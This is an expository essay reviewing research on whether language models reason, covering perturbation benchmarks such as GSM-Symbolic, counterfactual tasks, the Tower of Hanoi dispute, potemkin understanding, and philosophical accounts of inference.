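Most models did worse on the new questions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied among the 50 versions of the question set, and Gemma's best was more than 12 points above its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models can't reason logically and instead try to "replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data".

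The scores with new names and numbers support this claim much better for the small models than for GPT-4o, which lost a tenth of a point. The scores with extra clauses are weak evidence for any model, because those clauses make the problem harder. In one question, the price per minute of a phone call drops after ten minutes. The version with two extra clauses adds a second drop and a 25% discount on large bills, and people would make more mistakes on it too.

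### Comparing answers item by item

Testers who have an original and a variant of each question can learn more from the pairs than from the two totals. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 originals right and 85 of the 100 variants. It got both versions right in 83 pairs, only the original in 12, only the variant in two, and neither in three.

If the change made no difference, each of the 14 items that switched would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like 14 tosses of a coin. The probability of two gains or fewer would be

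$$\frac{\binom{14}{0}+\binom{14}{1}+\binom{14}{2}}{2^{14}} = \frac{1+14+91}{16{,}384} \approx 0.0065.$$

Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.013. If the change had no effect, a difference this lopsided would turn up only about once in 77 tries. The same totals could also have come from 10 losses and no gains, with a p-value of 0.002, or from 15 losses and five gains, with a p-value of 0.041. Readers can't tell which happened if only the totals are published.

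This calculation assumes that nobody picked the original items because the model had got them right. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any item correctly, and a tester keeps only the items it answered correctly on one attempt. Its score on the originals is 100% by construction, and on equally hard variants it will be about 90%.

Even a drop that is clearly not due to chance could have several causes. The model might have remembered some originals, but the variants might also have harder sums or less natural wording. Losing 12 items also doesn't show that the model wasn't reasoning on the 83 it got right in both versions. It may have reasoned through those, or it may have used a method that doesn't depend on the names and numbers.

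### Rechecking the GSM-Symbolic drop

Desi Ivanova and colleagues raised both problems, chance and harder sums, in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They saw nothing surprising in the variation among the 50 question sets. If Gemma has a 79.1% chance of getting each question right, luck alone gives its score on 100 questions a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.791 \times 0.209} \approx 4.1 \text{ points}.$$

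The actual figure was 3.0. It was probably lower because some questions are easy whatever the numbers, and others are hard.

Ivanova and colleagues also found that the one template Mirzadeh and colleagues printed in full could not produce the question it came from. The original question is about 62 toys, while the template draws the total from between 100 and 500. Larger numbers lead to more addition errors, especially when digits carry. From a separate test of plain addition, Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points that Phi-3.5-mini lost overall. However, it comes from a single template, and the same calculation for Llama 3 8B gave a difference of only 0.8 points.

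In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models on all the templates. The 50 variants of a question aren't independent, since a model that can't work out a percentage will fail most variants of a question that requires one. They therefore used a statistical model that gives each template its own level of difficulty to test whether being a variant lowers the odds of a right answer. For 8 of the 20 models, the difference between originals and variants was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time.

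The numbers in the variants tended to be larger than in the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had said. Once Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight models. They also tried four other ways of writing the worked examples, including as short computer programs. For five of the eight models, the difference was no longer significant with any of these four formats.

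The other 12 models may also have had a drop, because 100 originals are too few to reliably detect one of two or three points. And if there were no effect at all, we would expect about one significant result in 20 tests, not eight. The variants were probably harder for some of the small models, partly because of the larger numbers. That finding is much narrower than the claim that language models can't reason. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant on Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions and doubt that more statistical testing adds much.

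### Statements that should make no difference

When Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant statements to the questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, a drop that chance and larger numbers can't explain. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Several models did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant statement.

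A LessWrong post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), reports a rerun with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its irrelevant statements, so Opus wrote new ones for 945 questions. With these added, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. But many of the statements weren't clearly irrelevant. For example, one of them said that, after a review, three of a player's baskets turned out to be worth two points each and not three, which could well change the player's total. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the statements as irrelevant, and with those the drop was between zero and two points, too small to distinguish from chance.

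According to the post, the models make a reasonable guess. People don't usually mention that some fruit is small unless it matters, so a reader may assume that the small fruit shouldn't count. This probably accounts for part of the original drop. But the audit relied on a language model to decide which statements were irrelevant, and a statement that GPT-5.5 easily recognises as irrelevant will also be easy for other models to ignore. The filter may therefore have removed fair but tempting distractions along with the ambiguous ones. Opus also audited the statements and often disagreed with GPT-5.5. One kept 12% and the other 36%, although the drop was indistinguishable from zero either way.

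Some of the 2024 errors are also hard to explain as reasonable guesses. One question lists the prices of some school supplies, mentions that "prices were 10% cheaper last year", and asks how much Liam should pay now. The correct answer is \$291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered \$261.90, which is what Liam would have paid last year. A fairer test would have people answer the same questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues compare the models with a schoolchild who understands mathematics, but they give no scores for schoolchildren.

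### Changing a convention

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. They treat a task as a function $f_w$ that turns an input into an output under background conditions $w$. For addition, $w$ usually includes counting in tens. Someone who understands addition should be able to work in another base, where the procedure is the same but the answers differ. Base 9 has no digit 9, and a column carries when it reaches nine. In 48 + 34, the right-hand column adds up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so its digit is 3 and 1 carries. The next column is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 83, where base 10 would give 82.

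A model might fail such a question because it ignored the instruction to use base 9. Wu and colleagues therefore added a simpler check for each task, such as asking which number comes after a given one in base 9. These are some results for GPT-4, when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Usual rules | Changed rules | Check of the changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers, in base 10 or base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
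| Giving a program's output, with list positions counted from 0 or from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal, with knights and bishops in their usual places or swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Deducing conclusions from premises that fit common sense or violate it | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

Half of the chess openings were legal, so 53.6% is barely better than guessing. On most tasks, though, the models did better than chance under the changed rules, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

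The results for other bases are good evidence that familiarity mattered. GPT-4 scored higher in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use (60.2% and 74.0%), than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 (38.6% and 56.5%). If the difficulty depended only on distance from 10, base 16 should have had the lowest score.

The low scores don't show that GPT-4 couldn't add in base 9. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, its accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. This was still below its score in base 10, as Wu and colleagues stress, but most of the original difference was gone. There are thousands of pairs of two-digit numbers, so GPT-4 could not have memorised base-9 addition from 16 sums. The examples more likely helped it use a procedure it already partly had.

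Changed rules can also make a task harder for anyone. Another of the 11 tasks is to name a given note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. Musicians often recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues suspect that people could cope with all these changes given enough time, but they didn't test this. The models they tested date from early 2023.

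### Languages that nobody speaks

Inventing a language is a more drastic way to make familiar answers useless. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of made-up languages, with no examples of correct sentences. "Stochastic parrots" is a 2021 phrase for systems that string words together by how often they occur together, without regard to meaning. The researchers tested a strong version of this idea, that such simple patterns explain everything language models do. They reasoned that a system that relied only on these patterns would fail when the instructions call for text that hardly resembles anything people write.

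The experiment used GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, with Qwen3 run both with and without a chain of thought. Each model answered each prompt 50 times. In one set of prompts, one listed letter pairs that are rare in English as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. A model might produce these pairs simply because it had just read them, so another prompt listed the same pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. Rare pairs made up about 0.2% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical ordinary story and 57% in its typical new-language story. Llama 3, which had no training in following instructions, showed no reliable difference.

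The translation tasks are a stricter test because they have answer keys. In one task, the endings -qw, -jx and -kz mark the past, present and future in the first language. In the second language, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future. A model that copied the endings would turn every past event into a future one. This task has about 15 such rules. A harder one has about 17, and its correct answer shares no characters with the prompt, so copying can't help.

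On the harder task, Qwen with a chain of thought reached a median similarity to the answer key of 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sometimes gave exactly the right answer. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 distinctive strings from the tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

An exact translation under 17 unfamiliar rules is strong evidence against the idea that models only reproduce common sequences of words. It doesn't count against the weaker, more widely held idea that models match more abstract patterns, and Zimmerman and colleagues say explicitly that they haven't demonstrated reasoning. Failures can also depend on how a model is tested. Qwen did far worse on the harder task without a chain of thought, so anyone who had tested it only that way would have underestimated it.

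Zimmerman and colleagues also argue that the models' poor translations cast doubt on their high scores on standard benchmarks, which may not measure what they are supposed to. This argument is less convincing, because a task with 17 rules to follow at once may be harder than the benchmarks. If so, the poor translations don't make the high benchmark scores suspect.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

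In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and other researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers varied the size of problems rather than their content, using four puzzles whose rules stay the same as the number of pieces grows. They compared reasoning models with similar models that answer more directly, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3.

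On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as or better than the reasoning models and used less text. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models only delay this collapse and face the same "fundamental limitations" as ordinary models.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, first move the top $n-1$ out of the way, then move the largest, then move the $n-1$ back on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the smallest possible number of moves,

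$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1.$$

Ten disks take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767. The models had to write out every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

This way of scoring can make scores collapse as puzzles get larger, even if the model's ability doesn't change. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, whatever the size of the puzzle, its chance of a perfect solution is $0.999^{127} \approx 88\%$ for seven disks, $0.999^{1023} \approx 36\%$ for ten, and practically zero for fifteen.

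Alex Lawsen replied within days in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Lawsen credits to Anthropic's Claude Opus. Lawsen argued that the study failed to distinguish "reasoning from typing" and raised three main objections. The first is that the longest solutions don't fit within the amount of text a model can produce. At about ten tokens per move, fifteen disks need more than 300,000 tokens, but the models in the study had a limit of 64,000. The second is that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the models got zero for failing. The third is that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves but little thought, because a simple rule gives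 each one.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles is decisive for those items. The objection about output limits explains much less, because a ten-disk solution takes only about 10,000 tokens and models were already failing at around that size. Lawsen also reported that several models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for fifteen disks, but that program appears in many textbooks, so a model may remember it. Shojaee and colleagues had already found that giving a model the procedure in the prompt didn't prevent the collapse. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a long series of steps without error, rather than finding the procedure.

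Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in Spain reran both puzzles. They let the models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the limit on length. The models still struggled at around eight disks, so that failure was at least partly a real weakness. When the river crossings had a solution, the models succeeded even with more than 100 pairs, so the earlier failure on that puzzle came from a mistake in the test.

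It is unclear how much we can infer about reasoning from that weakness. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus describes the "intellectual whiplash" of reading about Apple's report of a "complete accuracy collapse" and then about models winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medals count against the view that the collapse revealed a fundamental limit on reasoning models, but they don't show that Apple's measurements were wrong, because newer models won them.

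### When people make the same mistakes

Most people would make an error if they tried to write out 1,023 moves of the Tower of Hanoi from memory, but nobody would conclude that they can't reason. Psychologists would say that the task also demands memory and attention, so a person's competence can be greater than their performance. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that we should judge people and machines by the same standard and make sure that both face similar incidental demands.

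This rule means asking what else a task requires before concluding from a failure that a model lacks an ability. Worked examples were one way to check this for base-9 addition. For the Tower of Hanoi, it helps to score each move separately and let the model record where the disks are. The rule also applies to success, which may come from a clue in the wording.

People are also sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. In 1985, Kenneth Kotovsky and colleagues gave people disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi and found that some were much harder than others, though the underlying puzzle was the same. The content of an argument can also affect how well people judge its logic. The argument "All flowers need water, and all roses need water, so all roses are flowers" has a true conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the same form of argument would prove that all cats are flowers.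 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models, like people, judge validity more accurately when valid arguments have believable conclusions and invalid ones have unbelievable conclusions.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared how 142 people and 46 language models answered questions about everyday situations. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns it on, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Nearly everyone gets this right. When the soup is on the table instead, the better answer is "colder", but people and models often choose "warmer". The share of people who answered correctly was 79% when the item on the table was coffee and fewer than 1% when it was stew.

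The people scored 71% overall. Google's Gemma 4 12B scored 61%, and the kinds of question that were hard for people were mostly hard for it too. When 70 other people saw some questions twice, the odds of a wrong answer the second time were almost four times as high if the first answer was wrong, so people's mistakes weren't just lapses of attention. Studdiford and Lupyan also switched off small parts of Gemma. Its answers became much less like people's when they switched off parts that respond to the subject matter than when they switched off parts that respond to the relations described.

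They conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. Some of the errors may have a simpler source, which the LessWrong post also suggests for the kiwis. A reader told that Ali turned on the stove may assume this involves the soup. That can't be the whole explanation, because the stove is just as irrelevant to the coffee, and most people got that question right. But it is a reason not to count every "wrong" answer as a failure to reason.

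If content effects like these proved that a system doesn't reason, they would prove that people don't reason either. Studdiford and Lupyan make this point, which counts against treating the small losses in a perturbation test as proof that a model only matches patterns. It doesn't show that models reason as well as people do, or in the same way. GPT-5.2 scored 87% on the everyday questions and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%, both well above the people, and their pattern of errors resembled people's less than Gemma's did. Their scores on these questions don't show whether they have a more abstract grasp of the situations or have learned better patterns.

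## Stating a rule and applying it

GPT-4 could usually name the next number in base 9, yet it got most of its base-9 sums wrong. Similarly, a model may correctly define a haiku as three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, then write a poem that doesn't fit. Its correct definition would then be poor evidence that it can write or recognise a haiku.

### Why a short exam works for people

Teachers also see only a finite number of answers, but a short exam usually satisfies them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why. It treats a concept as a rule that sorts texts into valid and invalid uses. A person's interpretation of the concept is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$. Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all relevant texts, such as possible definitions and examples, and $f(x) = 1$ if the person would accept $x$. The one correct interpretation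 is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of all interpretations that people might have, right or wrong.

An exam can be short because this set is small. Suppose people only ever misunderstand haiku in two ways: they think the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or they accept any three short lines. A teacher shows a pupil a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables. Both misunderstandings would lead the pupil to accept it, so a pupil who rejects it must have the right idea. Mancoridis and colleagues call a smallest set of questions that works like this a keystone set. In symbols, $S$ is a keystone set if, for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$,

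$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*.$$

Models have their own set of possible interpretations, $\mathcal{F}_l$. Imagine a model that applies the 5-7-5 rule correctly except that it rejects any poem about a cat. It still passes the teacher's test, which doesn't check for this mistake because no pupil makes it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend, and they call each text that the model gets wrong a potemkin.

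They conclude that keystone questions are valid for models if $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$. A weaker condition is also enough, that no wrong interpretation in $\mathcal{F}_l$ passes the test. To check either condition, testers need to know how models misinterpret concepts, which they can't learn from the exam. A score on a random sample of exam questions still predicts the score on others from the same source, but it may not predict how well a model uses the concept in other ways.

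### Define, classify, generate, edit

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models to define each concept and used the definition as the keystone. The models then had to classify examples as genuine or not, generate examples that met extra conditions, and edit texts so they did or didn't fit the concept.

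In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly stated that two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. But when asked for a possible third side of a triangle with sides 7 and 2, it answered 4. This breaks the rule because $2 + 4 = 6$, which is less than 7. The third side $x$ must satisfy $x + 2 > 7$ and $7 + 2 > x$, so it must be between 5 and 9.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate is the share of later questions a model got wrong about concepts it had defined correctly. For classification, where guessing gets half the answers right, Mancoridis and colleagues double this share, so that guessing would give a rate of 1.

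| Potemkin rate | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All seven models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The models therefore misclassified about 27% of the examples and failed 40% of the generating and editing tasks. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers, but it halves all three columns when only the first needs halving.

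The averages combine very different results. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time they were asked to construct games, though each had at most nine attempts. Claude never failed when asked to write examples of psychological biases. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 9% of the game theory examples but about 41% of the bias examples. The bias examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the majority view of three psychologists was used as the correct label. Whether a post shows "catastrophizing" is partly a matter of opinion, so some of these errors may be disagreements about the label.

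### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misapplies a concept might have a consistent but wrong idea of it, or no stable idea. In the paper's main example, GPT-4o explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft", which sounds closer to "frost" and "lost", the endings of the other two lines. It then correctly answered that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme.

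To measure this kind of incoherence, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, each model judged whether what it had written was an example. The score is again twice the share of disagreements. It averaged 0.22, meaning that a model contradicted itself about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored 0.04 and 0.03.

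Mancoridis and colleagues attribute potemkins partly to incoherence. This explanation fits GPT-4o much better than DeepSeek-R1, which contradicted itself only about 2% of the time but still failed 39% of the generating tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. Its failures must have had another cause, perhaps a consistent misunderstanding or the extra conditions in those tasks.

The paper also used self-grading on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model got a question right, it had to write five related ones, answer them and grade its answers. It also had to insert deliberate mistakes into some answers and grade those versions. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. In one case, a model correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. The paper calls the resulting rate a lower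 bound on potemkins, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But the count also includes cases where a model tries to insert a mistake, fails, and rightly grades the answer as correct. Such a model may understand the concept and just be bad at making mistakes on purpose.

### A formula or a person

In the potemkin benchmark, defining a concept and applying it are such different tasks that their scores are hard to compare. Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) compared two closely matched tasks that start from the same phrase in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*. In their Personal Relation Task, the prompt lists who is whose friend, enemy, parent or child in a group of six people, then gives a phrase such as "Amber's parent's friend". In the intensional task, the answer is a formula, friend(parent(amber)). In the extensional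 task, the answer is the person, Felicia, found by looking up Amber's parent and then that parent's friend.

"Intensional" here refers to the meaning of a phrase, not the description of a task. The prompts for both tasks included instructions and a worked example. Still, the formula specifies which lookups to make and in what order, so a model that writes the right formula but names the wrong person has stated a procedure that it didn't carry out correctly.

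Some versions of the task replaced the names and relations with arbitrary letters, so the formula became x(k(h)) and Felicia became q. Evelo and colleagues tested five models on phrases with two to five relations, and analysed the answers of 32 people on phrases with two. People named the right person 82.8% of the time and wrote the right formula 71.1% of the time. The models did better on formulas (95.0%) than on persons (79.8%).

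Those figures for the models include longer phrases that people never saw. These are the results for phrases with two relations:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Person, ordinary names | 84.4% | 96.5% |
| Formula, ordinary names | 89.1% | 97.8% |
| Person, letters | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Formula, letters | 53.1% | 93.8% |

The models outscored people on all four versions. People did worse with formulas only when the formulas used letters. They also had to type their formulas but picked the person from a menu. This evidence only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that people are better at finding referents and models are better at writing formulas.

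The evidence about models is stronger, because the gap between their two scores widened as the phrases got longer. With letters and five relations, they still wrote 91.5% of the formulas correctly but found the right person only 55.8% of the time. Small errors at each step could explain most of this drop. If a model gets each lookup right 90% of the time, it will find the right person $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the time with two relations and $0.9^5 = 59\%$ with five.

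Evelo and colleagues suggest that models lack "referential grounding", the link between words and things that people acquire by dealing with the world. Results from two models count against this as a full explanation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is Qwen2.5-32B with further training in writing out its reasoning. On the letter version with five relations, Qwen found the right person 25% of the time and the distilled model 77.5%. The further training was all text, so it gave the model no new contact with the world. These results are also a problem for *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), which claims that models can perfectly explain principles they cannot reliably carry out and attributes this to their architecture. The two models have the same architecture, so it can't by itself account for Qwen's failures.

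### What else the application tasks require

As with the Tower of Hanoi, a model can fail an application task for reasons unrelated to the concept. In the triangle question, GPT-4o had to answer with only a number, so it had no room to check its sums. The instructions for generating games included requirements such as a 3×3 table with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (ones where no player can do better without another doing worse). For symmetric games, one possible instruction was that every number in the table must be different, counting both players' payoffs. Taken literally, that is impossible, because both players in a symmetric game get the same payoff when they choose the same action.

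Defining a term may be unusually easy for a language model. Many textbooks and websites define "haiku" in similar words, so a model can give a good definition from memory, but it has no stored answer for how to fill a gap in a new poem. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related effect. GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, even though the decoding rule was the same.

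People also misapply concepts they can define. The LessWrong post points out that students memorise definitions to pass exams, and that Mancoridis and colleagues tested no people on their benchmark. Mancoridis and colleagues say only that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make mistakes like the ones in their paper. *Different views*, an article in *Nordic Studies in Mathematics Education*, reports that many studies have found a considerable difference between how students define a function and the idea of a function they use. For instance, a student may recite the general definition and still expect every function to have a single formula.

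If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate this objection and try longer keystones, which require a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They count a concept as understood if the model then answers ten more classification questions correctly. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added. They call this gain modest, but ten correct answers in a row is a strict standard. A model with an independent 91% chance of answering each question correctly would meet it only $0.91^{10} \approx 39\%$ of the time.

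The lack of human scores weakens the claim that no human would make these mistakes. It has much less effect on the practical conclusion that a correct definition is poor evidence of an ability to apply it. That conclusion is harder to extend to exams, because a good exam also includes application questions.

### Newer models

The models in the potemkin benchmark date from 2024 and early 2025. The closest follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), repeats the self-judging idea with ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but not the define-then-apply test. When models judged their own examples, agreement averaged 0.89 for valid examples and 0.67 for invalid ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Subtracting these from 1 gives 0.11 and 0.33 on the scale of the earlier incoherence scores. Their average is 0.22, the same as the 2025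 figure.

That match is partly luck, since the concepts and models differed. GPT-4o, the least coherent model in 2025, now agreed with itself almost perfectly on several tests of this kind, so the measure seems to depend heavily on the concepts and prompts. A tendency to say "yes" could also explain why models did better on valid examples. Consistency also doesn't guarantee correctness, because a model that always took haiku to be 5-8-5 would agree with itself every time. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models tended to repeat more of a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed.

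Other experiments show that a gap remains in some newer models under certain conditions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning switched off, correctly judged 93% to 96% of proposed answers on one kind of problem. When they had to list the acceptable answers themselves, GPT-5.1 scored 26 points lower and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8 points lower. However, listing every answer is harder than checking one, and would be for people too.

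*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small models in a simulated market where firms compete by location. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in nearly 30% of cases but carried it out in only one of 135. In one condition, GPT-5-mini described the right strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried it out in the same share, which the paper counts as closing the gap between the two. But the paper's table also lists a gap of 14.8% for that condition, apparently the share of cases in which the model described the right strategy and then didn't follow it. The totals can still be equal because the model also acted correctly in cases where its description was wrong.

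The strongest recent models rarely fail to apply a definition when the prompt supplies it. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) used 1,244 questions whose prompts give a familiar word a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%. Unlike the models in the potemkin benchmark, these models didn't have to recall the definition, which may have helped. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models can often name a celebrity's parent but not the celebrity when given the parent, yet have no difficulty when the prompt contains the facts. Some failures to apply a concept may likewise occur because the model doesn't retrieve a definition it knows. A tester could check this by putting the model's own definition into the prompt and asking the application question again.

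## What counts as reasoning

When a model applies a definition correctly, it has given a right answer. Whether it reasoned depends on what reasoning requires, and philosophers disagree about that. A short argument helps to compare their views:

*If Tolo is a wug, then Tolo is dorvish. Tolo is a wug. So Tolo is dorvish.*

Logicians call this form of argument modus ponens. It goes from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". The terms are invented, so nobody can reach the conclusion from prior knowledge of wugs. Suppose a tester gives a language model the first two sentences and asks what follows, and the model answers that Tolo is dorvish. The answer is right, but philosophers disagree about what else must be true for the model to have inferred it.

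### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

The philosopher Paul Boghossian sets the strictest requirement. Under his "Taking Condition", a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of this. In *What is inference?* (2012), he gives the example of someone who wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, and knows that if it rained, the streets are wet. They conclude that the streets are wet with almost no effort, but drawing that conclusion is still something they do.

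The condition that a thinker must treat one thought as a reason to believe another separates inference from association. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, imagines a depressed person who always follows the thought "I am having so much fun" with the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought helps cause the second, but the person doesn't treat their own fun as a reason to believe that there is so much suffering.

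In Boghossian's view, people who infer something make the premises their reason for believing the conclusion. Others can then judge that reason good or bad and hold the person responsible for how well they reasoned. Digestion can also go well or badly, but nobody is responsible for it in this way. A child playing hide-and-seek can meet these conditions, as when Jack sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree, thinks she wouldn't have left it there if she were hiding behind that tree, and decides to look behind another. Machines don't meet them, because when a machine gets something wrong we blame, at most, the people who designed, built or used it.

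On this account, the model hasn't inferred that Tolo is dorvish, and wouldn't have even if it had answered a million such questions correctly. It might write that the conclusion follows from the premises, but models can write out a rule that doesn't guide their answers. Millière and Buckner point out that, on accounts of this kind, a model without beliefs can't reason at all, and that it is controversial whether language models have beliefs.

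None of this shows that models lack an ability that people have. Boghossian stipulates which notion of inference matters for the study of knowledge and rationality, and allows that a looser notion may fit animals and machines. Whom we hold responsible depends partly on our customs, so it is also a poor guide to how a system gets from premises to a conclusion.

The Taking Condition also faces a regress, which goes back to Lewis Carroll. Suppose the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion by having a general thought, that whenever "P" and "if P then Q" are true, "Q" is true. Applying this thought to Tolo looks like another inference, which would need its own act of taking, and so on without end. Boghossian replies that a general state of mind can guide behaviour without further inference. A tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left doesn't have to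 reason from that intention to act on it. This is plausible, but then why couldn't a rule guide a thinker just as directly, without any taking? Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that we don't need the condition to understand inference, and that it can't explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inferring.

### Rules built into the system

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, keep the contrast with association but don't require the thinker to take anything to support anything. They define a "bare inferential transition" as a step from one mental state to another that meets three conditions:

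- Both states have parts that combine as words do in a sentence. "Bananas are often yellow" divides into meaningful parts in a particular way, whereas any piece of a photograph of a banana still shows something.
- A rule built into the system leads from the first state to the second because of how their parts are arranged.
- Nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

A rule is "built in" if a representation that fits its "if" part always leads the system to produce one that fits its "then" part, unless something such as a memory limit interferes. The system doesn't need to represent the rule, so Carroll's regress never starts. For inference, the rule must also be logical, meaning that it applies regardless of subject matter. A machine that always moves from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" follows a rule that isn't logical, because it is specific to rain and streets.

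Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment suggesting that people make such steps without being aware of them. Participants saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds, then "p" for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice. This made "q" easier to process. Flashing "q" instead did not make "p" easier to process, even though the first sentence had mentioned both. A mere association between the two would normally work in both directions.

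A tester can ask a language model whether "If Tolo is a wug, then Tolo is dorvish" and "Tolo is dorvish" together imply that Tolo is a wug. They don't, because Tolo could be dorvish without being a wug, but a model that only links the two terms may say yes.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that a disposition to act in line with a rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the rule built in. A system can get the results of modus ponens without having that rule built in, so even a perfect record on both kinds of question wouldn't satisfy them. A system can also have the rule but seldom follow it, if something keeps interfering.

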